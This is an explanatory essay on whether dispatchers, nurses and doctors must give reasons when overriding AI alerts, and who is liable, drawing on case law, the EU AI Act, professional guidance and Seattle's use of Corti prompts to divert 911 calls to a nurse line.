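# Overriding an AI Alert in Medicine and Emergency Dispatch: The Duty to Give Reasons and Who Is Liable

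## What it means to override an alert and have to explain it

Hospitals and emergency call centres now use software that checks incoming data for signs of danger and sends an alert when it finds them. An alert is a message that a case may need a particular action. The software may warn of cardiac arrest based on the sound of an emergency call, of sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs) based on blood results, or of bleeding based on a brain scan. The operator is the person who receives the alert and decides what to do, and may be a dispatcher, a nurse or a doctor. An operator overrides an alert by noticing it and deciding to act differently.

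People disagree about how much explanation the operator then owes, and to whom. A duty to give reasons is any rule that requires an operator to explain an override, whether by choosing from a drop-down menu or by answering questions under cross-examination. Supporters see it as a check on people who carelessly dismiss good warnings. Critics suspect that it teaches people to agree with the software, since agreeing usually involves no paperwork. The dispute is partly about money, because when a patient dies after a bad decision, the operator, the employer, or the company that made the software may have to pay.

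### One call, and two other cases

A man calls the emergency number because his wife has collapsed in the kitchen. He tells the dispatcher that she isn't awake and that she is sort of breathing, with a snoring noise. Gasps like that can continue for some minutes after the heart has stopped, and callers can easily mistake them for breathing. The software processes the same audio and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest.

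The dispatcher may follow the alert, sending the nearest crew at top priority and talking the husband through chest compressions. She may override it, for example because the husband now says that his wife has opened her eyes and asked what happened, and the dispatcher concludes that the wife fainted. Or she may never notice the alert, because she is typing in the address and trying to keep a frightened man on the line.

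A simple log of the call would show only whether she acted on the alert. It would not distinguish an override from a missed message, although only an override involves a judgment she could explain. Nor would it show why she followed an alert. She may have already suspected cardiac arrest, in which case the alert changed nothing. Or she may have believed that the woman had fainted, and started compressions anyway because of the alert. Following an alert that one's own judgment would have rejected is called deference. Most of the argument about reasons concerns disputed alerts, which are those that contradict the operator's own judgment.

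On a hospital ward, the same choice is slower and involves more people. Software recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis as new readings arrive, and it flags a man two days out of surgery with a fever and a fast pulse. His nurse may call the doctor and begin the hospital's sepsis routine of blood tests and early antibiotics. She may decide after looking at him that the pulse comes from pain and keep watching him, or the alert may sit unopened among a dozen other messages. Unlike a dispatcher, she can examine the patient, and she has minutes to decide rather than seconds. But if she passes the alert on and the doctor orders nothing, the doctor has overridden it, so a rule requiring reasons must specify who has to give them.

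A radiologist who overrides a flag on a scan has little extra explaining to do, because the report already contains the reason, or most of it. For example, software may mark a bright patch on a head scan as a possible bleed and move the scan up the queue. The radiologist recognises the patch as a harmless calcium deposit and describes it in the report. A missed flag also matters less with scans, provided the radiologist reads the whole image anyway.

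### How often the alert is right

Whether it is sensible to make people justify overrides depends a good deal on positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. This can be low even for good software, because the emergencies it looks for are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest, and that the software flags 9 of those 10 along with 5% of the other 990. It then produces 9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones:

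positive predictive value = correct alerts ÷ all alerts = 9 ÷ 59 ≈ 15%

If the same software handled 1,000 calls of which 100 were cardiac arrests, it would flag 90 correctly and about 45 wrongly, and the share of alerts that were correct would rise to 67%. In the first case, a dispatcher with perfect judgment who had to give a reason for each override would write about 50 explanations for every 9 alerts she followed, even though all her overrides were correct.

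Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It differs from deference, in which an operator gives up a view she has already formed, because an operator with automation bias may never have formed one. A duty to give reasons for overriding alerts might increase either automation bias or deference. It might also reduce the opposite fault, dismissing alerts out of habit because so many of them are false.

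### Who can be liable

Negligence is harming another person by failing to take reasonable care towards them. Courts judge it against the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent person in the operator's role. In the example, a court would ask what a competent dispatcher would have done with that caller and that alert on the screen.

An employer is generally liable for its staff's negligence at work, even if its managers did nothing wrong. It may also be negligent itself, for instance by installing software that nobody has tested on local calls. In many American states, special protections for dispatchers and public agencies limit both kinds of claim.

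Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, often without proof that the maker was careless. A maker facing such a claim may argue that the operator should have overridden the bad alert, and that her failure to do so was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that ends an earlier party's liability. Keeping a human in charge of the decision is therefore both a safety measure and a potential legal defence for the company that sold the software.

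### Four sources of a duty to give reasons

The most immediate source of the duty to give reasons is a mandatory field in the software. When the operator dismisses the alert, a box opens that will not close until she picks a reason from a list or types one. Some electronic prescribing systems do this when a doctor orders a drug despite an allergy warning. The field normally covers only overrides, and an operator who follows the alert goes straight to the next screen, though it is technically possible to require a reason for both choices. The box has the advantage of making the alert hard to miss, but in dispatch it takes up seconds while the caller is still talking.

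An employer can create the duty without changing the software, through a written policy that staff must note why they departed from an alert, or through a supervisor who asks them about it afterwards. The employer then decides which decisions staff must explain, and one that bought the software to change what its staff do has an obvious motive to ask only about overrides. The rule need not mention reasons at all. If managers call in the staff who agree with alerts least often, those people will soon learn to have an explanation ready.

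Professional record-keeping standards also generally call for doctors and nurses to note what they found, what they decided, and why. In principle, this applies whether they follow an alert or override it. "Antibiotics given because the software flagged sepsis" is as inadequate a note as "sepsis flag dismissed", because neither explains the clinician's own reasoning. In practice, clinicians may write less about the alerts they follow. Dispatchers work largely from scripted questions and may have no comparable tradition of writing up their reasoning.

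A court may also demand an explanation, possibly years later and even if no rule required one at the time. The patient's lawyer asks the operator why she acted as she did, and the court weighs her answer against the standard of care. If she or her employer failed to make or keep a record, the court may in some circumstances draw an adverse inference, a conclusion against the party responsible for the gap. The lawyer can ask why she followed an alert as easily as why she rejected one, but an operator who overrode a correct alert faces a time-stamped message showing that the software was right, whereas one who followed a false alert can at least point to the alert in her defense.

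A two-sided duty requires a reason for following an alert as well as for overriding it. In Seattle, the choice between this and a duty to explain only overrides would determine which patients the record protects.

### The Seattle Fire Department's prompts

In *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, Seattle Times reporter Daniel Beekman revealed in June 2026 that software from the Danish company Corti had been processing the city's emergency medical calls, and prompting dispatchers during them, without the callers' knowledge. Corti first used Seattle calls to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrest. Danish research had found the software quicker at this than human dispatchers but more prone to false positives. The department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement in 2019. For several years, according to assistant chief Chris Lombard, the department used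 the AI only to check the quality of calls that had already ended.

The live prompts also identify calls that could go to a nurse line. Seattle opened the line in February 2022 for callers with minor problems, and the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, said that dispatchers would be able to transfer roughly 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it (Seattle Fire Department, 2022). The city's ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, runs the line from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by car or order an ambulance. Since December 2023 Corti's software has processed every emergency medical call and put a message on the dispatcher's screen when a call fits the pattern for the nurse line. Scoggins told a city council committee in September 2026 that the message depends on the caller's words, pace and tone, and that the decision to send the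 call to the nurse line "still rests with the dispatcher" (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*).

Seattle's alerts prompt dispatchers to give callers less care than they would otherwise get, at least at first. A dispatcher who overrides a cardiac arrest warning may leave a dying patient without help, while one who follows a false warning sends a crew that nobody needed. In Seattle, by contrast, overriding is the cautious choice because it keeps the call in the ordinary emergency system, and the danger is in following a wrong prompt. If dispatchers had to give reasons only for overrides, Seattle's dispatchers would have to justify their caution but not their decisions to divert callers.

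The city also knows least about the diverted calls. In 2022 the department changed American Medical Response's contract so that ambulances ordered by the nurses no longer had to meet the city's time standards, and the city stopped tracking them. Scoggins told the committee that such calls "are now out of our system". KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) also reported that he acknowledged a gap in oversight. Pamela Hogan's case drew attention to the nurse line. According to the lawsuit that her estate brought against the city and the contractor, Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022 after a dispatcher transferred her, and died without receiving care. American Medical Response settled the suit in the summer of 2026. Her call came before the live AI prompts began, so it is evidence about the nurse line, not the AI, but it shows how badly a wrong transfer can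 end, whether a person or the AI suggests it.

The size of the prompts' effect is in dispute. In a press release, Corti (2024) quoted the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, who credited the company's technology and its "real-time prompting" with increasing referrals to nurse lines by over 50%. In May 2026 a department spokesperson told Beekman that the increase was actually 32%, and a Corti spokesperson said it was in line with the department's protocols. Even 32% would be a large shift for a tool whose advice dispatchers are free to ignore, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much of it the prompts caused. Calls were already rising, and dispatchers may have been getting used to a new service. More importantly, neither percentage measures how many of the extra transfers were right. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would even out differences between dispatchers, some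 of whom used the nurse line much more than others, but he reported in 2025 that this had not happened. He still described the system as validated and said the next step was to switch it on for more serious calls.

The city held no public review beforehand and never assessed the software under its surveillance ordinance, which requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. In May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether the prompts made callers better or worse off. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), which carried a further Seattle Times investigation that November, reports that a technology officer in the city government warned the department in 2019 that AI on these calls could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use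 on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of the same investigation, adds that she advised the department to plan for sharing details with the public, and that her recommendations "apparently went almost nowhere". Experts have since called on the city to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. Officials said in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme. The City of Seattle's *AI & Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) for a product named Corti Assistant has a file date of 31 August, more than two and a half years after the first live prompt.

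Lombard told Beekman that the department does not penalize dispatchers who ignore the prompts. Emily Brice, co-director of the nonprofit Northwest Health Law Advocates, thought this mattered because any incentive to agree with the AI would weaken human judgment in the final decision. The department's policy does not distinguish between a dispatcher who weighed a prompt and rejected it and one who never saw it. It also does not protect dispatchers from lawsuits or help a caller whose dispatcher followed a bad prompt. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argued that a person wrongly routed out of the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. A full answer would require a record of why dispatchers *followed* prompts.

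Neither Beekman's reporting nor Corti's product page mentions any field or rule that requires dispatchers to explain why they rejected a prompt. The product page compares the suggestions to a real-time second opinion and says agencies can build their own alerts from keywords. An employer may therefore have helped write the alert its staff receive, which would complicate dividing blame between employer and maker. Neighbouring Snohomish County is piloting a different assistant on emergency calls. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* describes it as a source of reference points that dispatchers can use, and it doesn't mention reasons either. Neither county, then, has a dispatch centre known to require an explanation. One may exist elsewhere, but until somebody documents it, a compulsory reason in dispatch is best treated as a proposal.

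### Where the disagreement lies

Some argue that an operator who rejects a warning should say why, so that others can check the decision and learn from it. Others answer that the override is the safeguard against bad software, and that an operator who uses it in good faith should not be punished or left to bear the burden alone. A third group would move liability to the institutions that install the software and the companies that make it, because they control how often the alerts are wrong and how much time operators have to check them.

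Firm answers to three questions would settle much of the disagreement. The first is whether a duty to explain overrides makes people defer to alerts or only makes them think harder before rejecting one. The second is whether deference helps patients, which depends on whether the alert or the operator is right more often when they disagree. A randomised trial at Copenhagen's dispatch centre offers some evidence on this. The third is whether a written reason protects its author in court or gives the patient's lawyer the strongest evidence in the case.

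## What the law asks of someone who follows or ignores an alert

Nearly all the law that applies to an override predates the software. A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused an injury. On a hospital ward nobody seriously disputes the duty, so a case about an alert depends on the other two points.

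### When the alert was right and nobody acted

Suppose the nurse of the man with a fever after surgery attributes his fast pulse to pain and overrides the sepsis alert. By the next morning he is in intensive care. His lawyer will have the times of the alert and the first antibiotic, and the gap will look bad. But a wrong decision isn't necessarily a careless one. The court asks whether a competent nurse, with this patient and this alert in front of her, could reasonably have kept watching him. For that purpose the alert is evidence about the patient, much like a blood result, and how much weight she should have given it depends on how often such alerts are right and what else she could see.

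Judges weigh the size of a risk against the trouble of guarding against it. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote this as an inequality, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is how bad the harm would be. English courts weigh the same things without the formula, as Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, points out.

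Under the inequality, a low positive predictive value is a poor excuse for dismissing alerts unread. In the invented example, 15% of the cardiac arrest alerts were correct. A dispatcher who dismisses them all accepts a 15% chance each time that somebody's heart has stopped, and saves only the few seconds it would take to ask whether the woman's chest is moving. If she asks and the husband says that his wife is sitting up and talking, P falls close to zero and the override is plainly reasonable.

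The patient must also show that acting on the alert would have made a difference. In England that means showing that it would probably have prevented the injury, which is hard after a cardiac arrest because most patients die even with prompt help. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005) the House of Lords refused damages to a man whose delayed cancer diagnosis had cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%, since he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. Some American states allow claims for a reduced chance of survival. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983) the Washington Supreme Court allowed one over a fall from 39% to 25%. A patient might therefore have a claim over an ignored alert in Washington but not in England, whatever the dispatcher's reasons were.

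### When the alert was wrong and somebody followed it

Suppose the nurse follows the alert and the doctor starts antibiotics, but the man has a clot in his lung that nobody looks for until the afternoon. The alert helps their defence by giving them a reason for what they did, but it doesn't decide the case, because a competent clinician would also have examined the patient.

Berz gives the example of a tool for spotting brain tumours early that fails to flag one. The doctor orders no further tests, and the delay does irreversible harm. She argues that relying on a tool that an official body has endorsed is reasonable on its face. The doctor's position is weaker if the patient falls outside the group the tool was designed for, if nobody has validated it on similar patients, or if other evidence contradicts it. When the potential harm is grave and the software's result has no discernible rationale,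 the doctor may have a duty to investigate further by conventional means.

NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, expects lawyers to ask much the same questions. Its September 2026 guidance lists three likely challenges: whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply their own judgment, whether they used it in line with guidance, training and regulatory approval, and whether they disregarded its known limitations. All three are easier to raise against someone who followed a bad alert than against someone who overrode a good one. The guidance also tells clinicians always to check an AI result before basing a decision on it. An operator who defers to a disputed alert, and can give no reason except the alert itself, would have trouble answering any of these challenges.

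### Eight scenarios from American malpractice law

The best-known account of the American position is *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019). It covers every combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions: whether the AI recommends standard care, whether its recommendation is right for the patient, and whether the physician follows it.

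| AI recommends | Right for this patient? | Physician | Outcome | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | Likely |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Injury | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Follows | Good | No |
| Non-standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injury | No |
| Non-standard care | No | Follows | Injury | Likely |
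| Non-standard care | No | Rejects | Good | No |

The physician is liable in only two rows of the table, and in both the physician departed from standard care and the patient was harmed as a result. Whether the physician agreed with the AI makes no difference in itself. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes the authors' conclusion that the "safest" legal use of medical AI is to confirm what the physician would have done anyway. They regretted this, because an AI that is better than current practice helps only when someone acts on its unusual advice. HealthExec quotes their prediction that doctors would be able to cite the AI's advice in their defense well before courts held anyone liable for rejecting it.

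Most alerts don't fit this scheme well. The professors had in mind software that picks a treatment, whereas a sepsis alert flags a possible condition, and everyone agrees on the treatment if the patient has it. Such alerts therefore belong in the top half of the table, where a physician who follows the AI is never liable and one who rejects it sometimes is. A doctor thinking only about lawsuits would conclude from those four rows that agreeing with the software is safest. Real cases are less tidy, because the table treats standard care as known in advance, while a court would have to decide whether a competent doctor would have suspected sepsis at all.

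Seattle's nurse-line prompts seem closer to recommending nonstandard care, so a dispatcher who overrides them is probably legally safer than one who follows them. The fire department could argue that a transfer is also standard care because it has adopted the nurse line as part of its ordinary service.

### Bolam, Bolitho and departures from guidance

English courts judge professionals by a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the hospital had neither given him a relaxant drug nor restrained him. The hospital was not negligent, because a responsible body of doctors worked the same way. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that the doctors' opinion must also have a logical basis.

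Under *Bolam*, if some responsible nurses would have called the doctor in response to a disputed alert and others would have kept watching, neither choice is negligent. *Bolitho* limits this protection. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), in which a family doctor had not sent a man with a head injury back to hospital. The chance of a serious problem was small, but the harm would have been so grave that the decision was indefensible even though an expert supported it. By the same reasoning, a ward where everyone dismisses sepsis alerts because most are false could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone does it.

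English law comes closest to a duty to give reasons when a clinician departs from national clinical guidance. In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), the High Court treated such a departure as calling for an explanation. The departure isn't negligent in itself, and a good clinical reason justifies it, but a court may infer negligence if the clinician gives no explanation.

An alert differs from a guideline because it is one product's prediction about one person, whereas guidelines come from committees that review published evidence about a whole class of patients. Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI recommendations, although she would require a justification once a tool meets certain conditions. But an employer can bring in the guideline rule through its own protocol. If a hospital's sepsis protocol tells nurses to call a doctor within half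 an hour of any alert, a nurse who overrides one has departed from the protocol, and her lawyer will have to explain why, even if she has never heard of *Price* and the protocol's author did not mean to create a legal burden.

The duty to give reasons arises in court. The rule does not require the nurse to write down her reason at the time, though a gap in the records can lead the court to draw an adverse inference.

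An English patient would normally sue the NHS trust, not the nurse. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued a statement on harm caused by AI. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes from it that *Bolam* still applies and that trusts using AI owe patients a non-delegable duty, which a trust cannot discharge by giving the task to someone else. NHS Resolution thinks claims are far more likely to target the treating organisation than the software's maker. Its schemes cover care given in the course of employment, even when staff used AI in ways their employer had not approved, but they do not cover the cost of defending a criminal charge of gross negligence. A hospital nurse who overrides an alert therefore has more reason to worry about losing her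 job or registration than about paying damages herself.

Doctors who work outside those schemes are more exposed to liability. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* warns that a doctor could bear the whole liability for following a mistaken AI suggestion, and would face a dilemma over rejecting one. Medical Protection defends doctors and pays claims against its members, so it has an interest in other parties sharing the cost, but its warning fits current law.

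### Dispatchers

Dispatchers' legal position differs from that of nurses and doctors, and it varies more from place to place. Most American dispatchers work for a city, a county or another public agency. Under the public duty doctrine, a government owes its emergency services to the public at large, so an individual cannot sue when they fail unless there was a special relationship, such as one created by a call-taker's express promise that help was coming. In *Cummins v. Lewis County* (2006), a man called 911, reported a heart attack and hung up. He died, and the Washington Supreme Court rejected the claim because nobody had given him an assurance to rely on.

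The same court allowed a claim to proceed in *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023). A woman had called 911 because her husband was having a heart attack, and the fire department's crews went to the wrong building first. The court held that because the city had undertaken to respond, it owed the couple an ordinary duty of reasonable care. It is unclear how far this helps a caller whom a dispatcher transfers to the nurse line after a prompt. The city could argue that it never sent a crew, and the caller could reply that the city took charge of her care when it answered and redirected her call.

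Many states also have immunity statutes that block claims for ordinary carelessness and allow only those for gross negligence, bad faith or wilful misconduct. California's statute protects emergency rescue staff in this way. In *Eastburn v. Regional Fire Protection Authority* (2003), the parents of a child who had suffered an electric shock alleged that the dispatcher had put them on hold. The state's Supreme Court thought that this fell well short of gross negligence.

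Michigan protects government employees from liability unless their conduct was "so reckless as to demonstrate a substantial lack of concern" for whether somebody got hurt. The state's Supreme Court held in *Robinson v. City of Detroit* (2000) that the conduct must also have been the most immediate and direct cause of the injury. After a cardiac arrest, that cause will usually be the arrest itself.

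Under rules like these, a dispatcher who notices an alert, asks one more question and overrides it is unlikely to be held liable, even if she is wrong and the patient dies. Someone who has stopped reading alerts is at greater risk of liability. The same protection covers a dispatcher who follows an incorrect alert, so immunity gives her no incentive to choose one over the other. It also doesn't prevent her employer from disciplining her.

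English ambulance services have no such immunity. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000) a doctor called an ambulance for a woman having a severe asthma attack. The London Ambulance Service accepted the call, but the ambulance took about 40 minutes to travel a few miles, and she stopped breathing and suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held that the service owed her a duty of care once it had accepted the call, although police and fire services ordinarily owe callers no duty to turn up. The trial judge had found that there was no good reason for the delay and that a crew member had falsified the record of the ambulance's arrival time. Lord Woolf said the answer might be different if a service had too few ambulances or had to choose between patients.

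A dispatcher would normally handle a cardiac arrest alert after the service has accepted the call, so this duty would apply. The nearest case on the standard of care is probably *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), in which a hospital receptionist gave a man with a head injury misleading information about how long he would wait. The Supreme Court held the trust to the standard of a competent and well-informed person doing the receptionist's job.

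The strongest statement about dispatchers' liability comes from a review of the cardiac arrest software at Copenhagen's dispatch centre. Volunteer experts from Z-Inspection, an initiative led by Zicari that assesses the trustworthiness of AI systems, carried out the review. In his slides on it, Zicari asks who is responsible if something goes wrong and answers, "Medical Dispatchers are liable," but cites no statute or case. In later slides he treats the matter as open, asking what legal consequences might follow from ignoring an alert and whether a dispatcher who does not defer to the tool needs to justify the decision.

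The slides also record that a responsible person at the centre authorised the system, and that the dispatchers had no part in designing it. Fewer than one in five alerts in the centre's randomised trial were correct. On those facts it would be odd for the dispatchers alone to be liable. Denmark compensates injured patients largely through a public scheme that does not depend on finding anyone at fault, so "liable" may describe a dispatcher's risk of complaints and discipline better than her risk of having to pay damages. The four words are best read as the reviewers' view of who would be blamed.

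### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows "high-risk" systems on the market but attaches duties to them. High-risk systems include those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending emergency services, or triage emergency patients. A cardiac arrest alert in dispatch seems clearly to fit this description. Medical device software is also high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, a condition that many sepsis alerts and scan flags will meet.

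Article 14 of the Act requires the maker to build the system so that a person can oversee it. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and decide in any particular situation not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, to monitor how the system runs, and to keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months.

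None of this obliges an individual dispatcher or nurse to justify an override. Article 14 gives her the means to override the system but doesn't require her to give reasons, and the logs record the system's activity without her reasoning. For remote biometric identification, the Act specifies what the logs must contain, including who checked the results, but it has no such list for emergency calls. The six months for which logs must be kept is also short compared with the three years a patient in England normally has to sue.

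Article 86 comes closer to a duty to give reasons, but mainly for following an alert rather than overriding one. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer took "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system. A caller sent to a nurse line because of a prompt could presumably use it. A caller whose dispatcher overrode a correct cardiac arrest alert would have a harder time, because the dispatcher decided against the output. The duty falls on the organisation, though the dispatcher may be the only person who can supply the explanation.

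These rules do not bind anyone yet. Berz, writing before the Act was amended, gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its obligations. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has since postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, they may also matter in ordinary lawsuits. In Germany, for example, Berz notes that a person can claim damages if somebody breaches a statute meant to protect them. A hospital that kept no logs might face such a claim, though the patient would still have to show that the breach caused the harm.

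### What professional bodies ask for

Some professional guidance goes further than negligence law or the AI Act by calling for individuals to give reasons. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. Under that guidance, a doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a rationale, and acting without one may fall below the standard of care. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document the rationale and be ready to defend it if the patient does badly.

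Both doctors therefore owe reasons, but the Federation asks only the one who disagrees to write them down. This difference could matter a good deal on a busy shift, since the doctor who agrees can wait to give a rationale until somebody asks. The guidance doesn't bind doctors by itself, but a state board can adopt it or use it when judging a complaint.

Later American advice is more even, asking for reasons whether a clinician follows or rejects the AI. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide by the firm Jones Walker, recommends recording the specific recommendation, the clinician's reasoning for accepting or rejecting it, and any changes. Dan Silverboard, a health care lawyer interviewed in Shryock's *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (2026), advises doctors to note whether they used AI, whether they followed it, and why. He added that some states have legislated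 on this and that medical boards have issued guidance, naming North Carolina. Doctors in those places may already have a formal duty to record their reasons, depending on the state's rule.

Accreditors have not yet addressed the subject. The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American health care organisations, published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. According to Chambers, the guidance is not binding and covers governance, privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events.

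British advice is similar, and is consistent with a duty to give reasons for following an alert as well as for overriding it. NHS Resolution wants organisations to build their staff's confidence in documenting clinical reasoning alongside AI use, and to know which version of a tool was running at the time. In a September 2026 opinion piece, Daniel Sokol recommended that clinicians have, and record, a justification for accepting or rejecting an algorithm's advice other than the fact that the algorithm gave it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cautions that his article is not peer-reviewed research, but endorses the advice because it would make disagreements between clinician and software visible in the patient's record.

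All these bodies address doctors, clinicians or the organisations that employ them. An American dispatcher usually holds no medical licence, so a medical board has no authority over her, and the advice would apply to her only if her employer adopted it. The Danish case is somewhat different. Zicari describes Copenhagen's dispatchers as highly trained professionals, but he too found no settled answer on whether they had to justify rejecting an alert.

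### No ruling yet

As of autumn 2026, no court is known to have decided a case about an overridden AI alert. In 2019 Price and colleagues found essentially no case law on liability for medical AI of any kind. NHS Resolution wrote in September 2026 that the law on standards of care with AI tools was still developing and that case law had not yet clarified it. Any account of the law in either country is therefore a prediction based on older cases about drugs, head injuries and late ambulances.

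The American litigation that has gone furthest concerns insurers. Chambers reports that a federal court let breach-of-contract claims proceed against a large Medicare insurer accused of using an algorithm to deny coverage, because its policies had promised that clinical staff would make the decisions. The court later ordered the insurer to disclose a great deal about the algorithm. When a hospital or dispatch agency assures the public that a human always decides, that assurance isn't usually a contract, but a patient's lawyer could use it to ask how often staff rejected the software's advice and what happened to those who did.

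Sokol reported that NHS Resolution had received the first claims against clinicians in which AI was a possible factor in the patient's care, and that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had received referrals about misuse of AI. A judge may not rule on such a claim for years. Parties settle most negligence claims, as American Medical Response did with Pamela Hogan's estate, and a settlement sets no precedent.

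Legislation could come sooner in the UK. Members of the National AI Commission, which advises the British government on regulating AI in health care, agreed early in their work that uncertainty about liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. They considered accountability, among other issues, and published their recommendations on 10 September (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The government has promised to respond but has not yet done so.

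## The case for requiring a reason

With the law unsettled, supporters of a duty to give reasons have to argue from the benefits of giving them, starting with those to the patient. Suppose the woman in the kitchen dies after the dispatcher overrides the cardiac arrest alert. Her husband will want to know whether anybody took the warning seriously. He couldn't learn this from the log alone, which would look the same whether the dispatcher had asked two good questions or none. A written reason would show that she made a decision and give him something definite to dispute, though it wouldn't prove that she was right.

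Employers need reasons too, because override rates alone are nearly useless for spotting carelessness. If one dispatcher rejects 90% of alerts and her colleague rejects 60%, either may be doing the job well, because many alerts are false. But if the one who rejects 90% keeps entering "patient breathing normally" on calls where the recording contains no question about breathing, her supervisor has found a problem. Requiring a reason might also improve decisions, since a dispatcher who knows she will have to report whether the patient is breathing normally has a motive to ask.

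Prejudice is harder to catch. Nobody enters it as a reason, and many people who act on it don't know that they do, but it could still show up across many records. Suppose dispatchers at a hypothetical centre give "caller unreliable" as their reason in 4% of all overrides, but in 15% of those where the caller speaks halting English. No single entry would look suspicious, but the difference would justify listening to the calls. In Seattle, where the danger lies in following a prompt, the fire department would need reasons for its transfers to the nurse line to run the same check.

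Reasons would also help the software's owner find out which alerts are wrong and why staff ignore the good ones. *To explain or not to explain?* reports that dispatchers in Copenhagen's randomised trial rarely acted adequately on the alerts. According to Zicari's slides, the experts who later reviewed the system had only hypotheses about the cause, such as a lack of trust. If the dispatchers had ticked a reason each time, the reviewers would have had some evidence. Frequent entries of "patient already talking" would suggest a fault in the software, and frequent entries of "noticed too late" would suggest a problem with the screen. British regulators want more of this kind of information. At its third meeting, the National AI Commission treated clinician liability and feedback loops as a single topic, and discussed how to improve the feedback that health professionals and providers get on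 the incidents they report.

A reason alone can't show that an alert was false, because the operator may be confidently mistaken, so the owner also has to find out what happened to the patient. The scheme also depends on people writing something informative in the box, and whether they do is an empirical question.

### Berz's argument

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, makes the most careful legal argument for requiring clinicians to explain why they override an AI alert, though most of the argument is about exceptions to that requirement.

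Berz first argues that a doctor is not careless merely for disagreeing with software that is more accurate than the average doctor. She quotes a 2019 article by Froomkin and others, who thought that malpractice law would require the use of a demonstrably superior machine in some areas of diagnosis. Berz replies that an average shows little about a particular case, because doctors differ in skill and software that beats the average doctor may not beat this one. To prove negligence, a patient would have to show that the software's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor, and the figures needed for that comparison rarely exist. An average can also hide a group for whom the software works badly. A rule of always following the software might then make most patients safer at the expense of people with rare conditions, or of minorities under-represented in the training data.

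One could object that medicine already relies on averages. Blood tests are also sometimes wrong, and a doctor who disregards one has to be able to say why. Berz answers that doctors can rely on a drug having met clear standards of safety and efficacy, even if they know nothing about the trial, whereas the approval of medical software gives no comparable assurance. Her objection to accuracy is therefore partly an objection to current testing, and it would be weaker if good trials showed how a product performed on patients like the one being treated.

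A duty to explain an override can arise, on her account, only where four conditions hold:

- The software is lawfully in use. It has regulatory approval, and the patient has given informed consent where that is necessary.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service in England, has endorsed it. Settled professional custom might eventually take the place of a formal endorsement.
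- It is applicable to the patient, who falls within the group and the purpose for which the makers designed it.
- Its output is open to interpretation, so that the clinician can understand in clinical terms why the software produced it.

Approval mainly concerns safety and technical compliance, while NICE also considers whether a tool is clinically effective and worth the money before endorsing it. Clinicians can't audit complex software themselves, so Berz wants someone competent to have audited it before the law requires anything of clinicians.

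Berz's most demanding condition concerns interpretation. She argues that "a recommendation that cannot be interrogated cannot readily ground a duty of compliance." She contrasts a bare score, such as a 0.72 risk of malignancy, with a display that also gives the size and growth rate of the lesion, the uncertainty in the estimate, and whether the patient is unlike the people in the training data. A doctor can compare the fuller display with what she knows about the patient and say where she disagrees, but she can only agree or disagree with a bare score. Berz doesn't ask for full disclosure of how the software works.

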